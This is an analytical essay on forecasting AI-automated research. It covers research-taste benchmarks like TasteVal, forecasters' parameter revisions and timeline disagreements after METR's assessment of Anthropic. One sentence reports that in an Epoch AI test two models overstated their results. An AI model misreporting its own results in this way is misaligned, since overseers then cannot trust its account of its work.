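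They keep the problems secret so that no AI can train on them, but they published one they had decided not to use. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) from a pool ten times that size, and a fixed program trains a small model on the selection. The score depends equally on how well the model predicts text in each of nine languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher must decide how strictly to filter the Chinese pages and how many times to repeat the Zulu ones.

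The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. P-Zero paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

TasteVal expresses taste as a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. The table compares this multiplier with the final score after all 40 hours, scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

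| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The final score doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

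These results are compatible because progress on a problem tends to flatten. If an expert improves only slightly in the last 20 hours, a model that ends up slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score halfway through. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold while the final score rose by about 60%. The AI Futures Model requires the compute measure because it treats taste as a multiplier on experiments. But some of the acceleration may come from models reaching the flat part of the curve, where a small improvement in the solution saves a lot of compute.

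The change of pace seems fairly robust. When Jaffe and Sherburn varied the method, the median estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. They are less sure of any one model's multiplier, because results on individual problems often differ by orders of magnitude.

The transcripts show that the models still have weaknesses. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between repeats of the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, although it needed less compute overall than the experts.

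### What the forecasters changed

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead helped P-Zero design the evaluation. They revised their parameters in August, before the results came out but after preliminary results had put Opus 5 level with the experts. Lifland raised the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and the gap between median and top researchers from 3.7 to 4. Halstead, who was publishing parameters for the first time, chose 2.69 and 4.35, partly because of the same results. Kokotajlo left the slope at 3.0 because it was already higher than theirs. Halstead also took the results as a sign that the Automated Coder was closer, reasoning that if human-level taste is nearer, human-level coding probably is too.

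Comparing these values with the final results requires a common unit. Jaffe and Sherburn use points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that taste doubles about every 8 points with Kokotajlo's parameters. The figures below for Lifland and Halstead are that number scaled using their slopes and gaps.

| Estimate | Slope | Gap | Index points per doubling of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, until December 2025 | | | 15.7 |
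| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | about 12 |
| Lifland, from August | 2.3 | 4 | about 10 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | about 8 |
| Kokotajlo | 3.0 | about 4 | about 8 |
| TasteVal, since December 2025 | | | 4.6 |

The forecasters' slopes differ much less than the slopes for the benchmark's two periods. Someone who expects the recent pace to last should use a steeper slope than Kokotajlo's, while someone who thinks it is a temporary effect of new training methods could defend a shallower one than Lifland's. Lifland revised his slope slightly towards the recent trend, which makes sense given that he had seen only preliminary results on problems chosen because they are easy to score.

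The choice between Kokotajlo's parameters and TasteVal's recent pace can decide whether taste alone is enough for acceleration. The AI Futures Project estimates that the index is rising by 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa assumes, the index rises about 4 points each time effective compute doubles. Over the same doubling, taste doubles about 0.5 times with Kokotajlo's parameters and 0.9 times at TasteVal's recent pace. At an r of 1.39, taste must double 0.72 times, so taste alone is enough at TasteVal's pace but not with Kokotajlo's parameters.

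Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same comparison in the full AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's other parameters. Using TasteVal's recent pace raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and brought the median date of superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the pace since December continues, that it carries over from one chip to large clusters, and that the parts of taste they didn't test improve just as fast.

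They also used the result to extend the model of Cunningham and colleagues, who had left research taste out of their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI directs all experiments and companies spend no research money on people, taste has recently been improving fast enough for acceleration over most of the range that Cunningham's team considered plausible for the returns to better researchers. If a third of spending still goes to people, that pace is enough only in the upper half of the range, and if experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget, it isn't enough anywhere in the range. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI spent roughly a third on staff and two thirds on compute. If most of that compute goes to experiments, taste would not yet be improving fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

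### When the answer is hard to check

Every problem in TasteVal has a clear score, usually available within ten minutes. In real research, people often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems in which they told the AI that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The human experts had seen the scoring, which biases the comparison against the models.

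Both models did worse without the score, but the newer one kept its lead. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and about 9 times as efficient without it. This suggests that removing the score lowers a model's taste but doesn't reduce how fast taste improves from model to model. If so, forecasters who rely on TasteVal would be only a few months too early, because a multiplier that doubles every three months makes up for a halving in three months. But the evidence comes from two models on four problems, and the intervals are wide enough to allow a much larger effect on the rate of improvement.

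In October 2026, Epoch AI tested something closer to invention. It asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

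GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested on TasteVal, where its multiplier was 0.59, meaning it needed about 1.7 times as much compute as the best experts. That is far better than 15%, even though a method's gain can be measured too, so the lack of a score is probably not the whole problem. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final solutions. It found many new combinations of known methods and some modified methods, but no newly invented components. The human experts' solutions contained none either. TasteVal rewards people and AI for using known ideas well, and can't show which of them is better at finding new ones.

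Epoch AI's comparison is harsh in a different way, because it compares AI with a human method that had worked well enough to become known. Most researchers given the same budget would probably have failed to match that method. The 15% result therefore means that AI is well short of a successful human project, but we can't tell from it how AI compares with a typical attempt.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and a single round of tests can't show how quickly judgment is improving. The results do fit the general picture, in which AI has mastered the engineering before the judgment.

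METR included judgment tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

According to the same account, Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being worth using. The ratings do suggest real improvement within a year, but a change in verbal grades can't be converted into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

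### Choosing the question

TasteVal does not test whether models can pick a problem worth solving, which is the part of taste that researchers have most trouble measuring. *TastyBench*, an early attempt from December 2025, asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. It found that leading models were quite bad at this, but suggested that citations may be a flawed measure of a project's value.

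An alternative is to compare models' judgments with those of experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among the researchers themselves was 77%. With only 92 pairs, the 60% could easily be off by ten points, so the model may have done little better than chance. The researchers reached 77% only after discussing their disagreements and discarding judgments they weren't confident about. A reader of the *TASTE* post objected that neither side had a fair chance to form a considered opinion, because the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and the model did little thinking and no web searches.

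In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and checked how closely these matched the work that the same research communities published in 2026. The models roughly matched the communities' broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. A brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly, so the test measures how well AI predicts what researchers will do more than how well it could direct their work.

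The same split between designing a study and choosing its question appears in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly did not choose better questions.

AI could plausibly improve more slowly at choosing questions, because reinforcement learning needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that reinforcement learning won't work for taste, because it can take years to find out whether an idea mattered, and even peer reviewers often can't tell in advance. If that is right, Jaffe and Sherburn's assumption that the untested parts of taste keep up with the tested ones is too generous.

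Models may still get better at these parts as a side effect of general progress, and METR's evaluation-design grades are a small piece of evidence that they do. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that companies may not have trained for taste directly yet. So it is reasonable to use TasteVal as evidence about how well AI chooses and interprets experiments, while expecting taste as a whole to improve more slowly.

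Testing successive models on both TasteVal and choosing research questions would help show how far progress on choosing questions lags. If AI is always a year behind on choosing questions, the slope from TasteVal is about right and the forecast only needs a delay. If the lag grows with each generation, the slope is too steep.

### Beyond the best humans

More testing could largely show how good AI's taste is today, at least for problems with a score. Opus 5.5 beat the best of two or more experts on each problem, which is different from beating the best researcher in the field. Suppose the baseline is the best of three people drawn at random from the researchers in the AI Futures Model, and that the top one in a thousand researchers has four times the median researcher's taste. The baseline would then be about 1.5 times the median, and Opus 5.5 would be at 3.4 times, not far below the top.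 P-Zero could check this by hiring more people, including a few of the most successful researchers at AI companies.

The level also depends on how much a company spends on the model's thinking. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its cost rose by about half and it became about 1.4 times as efficient with compute, though the efficiency gain was within the margin of error.

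An acceleration driven by research taste depends mostly on how much AI's taste improves beyond the human range. At the recent pace, two more years would multiply it by 256, while a top researcher's taste is only about 4 times the median researcher's. Nobody has seen a researcher that good, and the differences in taste among people give little indication of whether one is possible.

TasteVal can still measure models that are somewhat better than the experts. Its problems leave plenty of room for better solutions, and P-Zero already compares the newest models with Opus 5.0 rather than people. If the multiplier stops growing on these problems, forecasters will be able to see it. But they won't learn much about larger experiments or problems that need new ideas.

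One part of taste is predicting experiments' results, which can save a researcher from having to run them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. Accuracy has a limit, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and that limit, and if the trend continues, future models will close 90% of it by late 2030. This progress is considerably slower than the recent trend in the compute multiplier.

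Human judges become a poor standard for measuring how well AI chooses research questions once AI chooses better than they do. If a model and an experienced researcher disagree about which project is better, a low agreement score can't show whether the model's taste is worse or better. Someone has to carry out both projects and compare the results. An AI company could do this by funding a random sample of the projects that its researchers and its AI propose, then checking a year later which ones had led to improvements. But by then, if the recent pace continued, AI's taste in designing experiments would be 16 times what it was when the projects began.

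## Did a year of new evidence bring forecasters together?

Seeing the same study usually brings two people's estimates closer together, by an amount that depends on what kind of errors the study has. An invented example using r, the returns to research effort, shows how to calculate this.

Suppose one person thinks r is about 1.5 and another thinks it is about 0.7. Each prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. A study then estimates r with a standard error of 0.5. Each person should average the prior and the result, weighting each by one over its squared error, so the prior keeps a weight of

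$$\frac{1/0.3^2}{1/0.3^2 + 1/0.5^2} \approx 0.735$$

The gap between them therefore shrinks from 0.8 to 0.59, whatever the study finds. If it finds an r of 2.0, the first person moves to 1.63 and the second to 1.04. Both now think automated research would accelerate, though most of their disagreement remains.

More studies would help if their errors were independent. But suppose they all measure research effort by counting papers, and this throws every estimate off by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging the studies would not remove that error.

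| Number of studies | Gap if errors are independent | Gap if the studies share a bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.51 |

A single study without the bias and with a standard error of 0.3 would cut the gap to 0.40, which no number of paper counts could do. So one company's records of who did its research could narrow the gap more than dozens of further paper counts.

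Evidence can also push two people further apart when neither has made a mistake. If the first person is less certain (a standard deviation of 0.6) and the second is more certain (0.2), a result of 2.0 moves the first person's estimate to 1.80 and the second's only to 0.88, so the gap between them grows from 0.8 to 0.92.

### Two forecasters with one model

Kokotajlo and Lifland are a good test case because they use the same equations, follow the same data and define the Automated Coder in the same way. These are their median dates for its arrival, after any adjustments to the model's output.

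| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | just over 2 years | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | 2 years | Faster growth in time horizons, more useful coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 26 months | New estimates based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier | about a year at most | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

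The last row is inferred from their forecasts of a later milestone. Over the earlier rows, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates both moved about two years earlier, and the gap between them hardly changed. But the gap grew relative to the time remaining. In December Lifland expected to wait about 1.6 times as long as Kokotajlo, and in August 2.7 times as long.

One reason is that they drew different conclusions from the same measurements. In December both had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR improved its task suite and tested several new models, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need.

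The AI Futures Project had other reasons for the April revision that don't correspond to any one parameter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year in early February, nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whom the forecasters respect also kept predicting automated research sooner than the forecasters did. The forecasters gave these predictions only a little weight, but they reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been good evidence against one arriving by then.

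Part of the gap comes from adjustments the forecasters make outside the model. In December, Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 (the April update puts his December date at early 2032). In April, the model gave dates 17 months apart when run with each forecaster's median parameters, but their final dates were about 24 months apart. Measuring the model's parameters could not have closed the remaining gap of about seven months.

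Lifland adjusted mainly because of experience with the group's previous model. That model had forecast December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland had said 2030 because he thought the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes, and in August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he was forecasting an even stronger milestone for 2027. If that forecast is right, his earlier adjustment went in the wrong direction.

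The AI Futures Project also changed its forecasting question slightly in August. It now forecasts what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. Some of the change in August may therefore come from the new condition rather than new evidence, and part of the earlier gap may have come from different assumptions about government intervention.

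The medians hide a much larger disagreement about how long an Automated Coder might take. In August Lifland and colleagues published these 80% intervals.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

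They nearly agreed on the earliest plausible date, but their latest plausible dates were 40 years apart. Evidence of fast progress does little to narrow that gap, because Lifland's late dates come from scenarios in which progress hits an obstacle that hasn't appeared yet.

A reader had asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of data would reduce this uncertainty. One of the forecasters replied that the uncertainty should shrink on average, but could easily grow if timelines began to look longer. Growth in chips and staff is likely to slow in later years, so a delay would spread the possible dates over a longer period.

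One forecaster's view can shift about as much as two forecasters' views differ. In comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster placed their own view between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After working through the numbers more carefully, they said they were close to Lifland on both the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. They also admitted that these views weren't stable on reflection.

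### Three methods, nearly one date

By August, Kokotajlo had three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, using time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. All three gave nearly the same date. He said he had guessed the parameters without working out in his head what dates they would give, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

The revenue method shows how much these results depend on a guessed threshold. The leading AI developer's annualized revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters expect growth to slow to between 5- and 7-fold a year, and they project revenue forward at that rate until it reaches the threshold, which is the level they would expect of a company that has just built an Automated Coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year, doubling the threshold delays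 the date by about five months, and raising it tenfold delays the date by 15 months. Nobody has observed this threshold or the corresponding ones for time horizon and uplift.

Kokotajlo's fourth comparison was with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025 that described month by month how AI might develop. The group estimated in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier because of this comparison.

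All four dates come from people with a long-standing view of when the Automated Coder will arrive. The forecasters say they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. Lifland, however, had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters. The three methods also share assumptions about growth in compute and research, so a mistake in those would move the dates from all three together.

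Lifland used the same three methods with different guesses, made some adjustments and arrived at a date 26 months after Kokotajlo's. The agreement among Kokotajlo's results therefore shows mainly that his guesses are consistent with each other. That has some value, because inconsistent guesses would have revealed a mistake. Matching dates would be more impressive if people who had never forecast an Automated Coder had chosen the three thresholds separately.

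### Convergence in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts more than anything else that year. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had been very unlikely under their models. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much. A company with this AI would rather rely on it entirely for research than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Such a company presumably wouldn't need human programmers either, so Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder must now be the end of 2027 or earlier, at least two years sooner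 than in August. Kokotajlo's median was already November 2027.

This convergence is real, but it depends heavily on METR's report. Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and its parameter distributions, and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the speed-up inferred from the report. The remaining futures had a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later because many of the fastest futures no longer fitted. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

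People who filter their simulations by the same observation will tend to agree, because they have thrown out many of the futures they disagreed about. If the observation is wrong, they will all be wrong in the same direction, like the two people whose studies shared a bias. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. When a model gives a measurement less than a 4% chance, that is a reason to check the measurement as well as to doubt the model.

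The forecasters also looked for the cause of the model's error in both its parameters and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. Their dates converged even though they had not identified which parameter was wrong. They still disagreed about what comes after the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

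Other people read the same report differently. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) retreated from an earlier post that largely endorsed METR's findings. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. It would also be natural for Anthropic to give its researchers more chips as AI made them more productive.

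Tadepalli also tested the large uplift figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. He calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. At the median, they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same method, this implies that researchers are only about 1.3 times as fast with the newest models as with GPT-5.2. The total uplift must be higher, because it includes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but it is probably not sevenfold.

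Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR's evidence concerns progress towards automating AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this automation may happen soon but doubt that it will quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in every field, because companies would still have to collect data from outside AI research. If they are right, METR's report should hardly change their dates for superintelligence.

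Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and thinks many people should have updated months before METR's report appeared. Kokotajlo and Lifland's record gives some support to the claim about updating, since they moved their dates earlier three times in a row, and forecasters who weigh evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But three revisions in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance, and when the group replaced its model in December, the new one gave later dates.

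### What changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limited its usefulness. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and experts in every field by 2030.

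Some of the evidence came from AI companies. Besides METR's findings, Patel cites the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most, whose use rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

But a particularly important reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Toby Ord had pointed out that AI is automating proofs but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know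 whether a change makes training more efficient or models smarter, which it can measure.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is choosing a measure that AI can't game. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also responds to the worry that progress depends on new data, citing a study he commissioned of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, but most of the data improvements came from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without outside experts.

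This is a reasonable argument that AI can develop much of the judgment that AI research requires, but it is weaker evidence about experiment compute. An AI can try thousands of proofs and have a program check each one, but it has to train a large model to find out whether a new design works at that scale. Progress in mathematics could therefore change a forecaster's estimate of how fast research taste improves without making the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute any less uncertain.

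### Why Ege Erdil still says 2040

That uncertainty is a large part of Ege Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

Erdil says his biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo is over how likely a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, AI researchers have a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, but they use both so much more efficiently that better AI keeps leading to better AI, through many orders of magnitude of improvement, before the process dies down. Erdil's rough example is ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence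 doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo gives it over 50%. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research.

They disagree mainly about the models' parameter r when compute is fixed, which depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. METR assessed how much AI has already sped up research while Anthropic kept buying chips, so Erdil can accept the whole assessment and still expect a long wait.

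The difference in their medians also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an explosion that brings full automation by 2029, and spreads the remaining 80% evenly over later years so that the median is 2040. If the chance of an explosion rises to 40% and the rest is still spread evenly over the same later years, the median moves to about 2034, and at 50% it reaches 2029. To move from 20% to 50%, this person needs only evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on, including that either probability is high enough to call for serious preparation.

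### Would questions about next year help?

Forecasters sometimes try to resolve long-run disagreements with questions that will be answered soon. These help only if the answer depends on who is right. Suppose one person gives an explosion by 2029 a 50% chance and another gives it 20%. They pick a question about next year whose answer is 60% likely to be yes if an explosion is coming and 40% likely otherwise. A yes moves them to 60% and 27%, and a no moves them to 40% and 14%. By either person's estimate, the gap shrinks on average from 30 percentage points to about 29.

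A question with chances of 90% and 10% would narrow the gap far more, to an expected 14 points by the first person's estimate and 11 by the second's. But such questions are hard to find, because most things that would happen next year on the way to an explosion could also happen without one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored short-term forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament, which covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The results therefore give no general reason to trust one group over the other about the more distant future.

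The results are different for recent AI progress alone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' expectations of slow progress over the next year or two. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress would accelerate on a fixed supply of chips, because the supply wasn't fixed at any point in those 18 months.

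To find more useful questions, forecasters need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an explosion would be if METR's time horizons doubled four times next year. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. After talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, he lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. If AI became good at conditional forecasts, it could search thousands of possible questions for the few on which people like Erdil and Kokotajlo expect different answers.

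The two men's predictions for 2027 offer a first test of their disagreement. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His predictions are ambitious, but Kokotajlo would presumably expect at least as much, so their success would do little to show who is right. The arrival of superintelligence by then would settle the dispute in Kokotajlo's favour. Its absence would be weaker evidence against him, because he already allows that full automation of AI research might take until 2028 or 2029.
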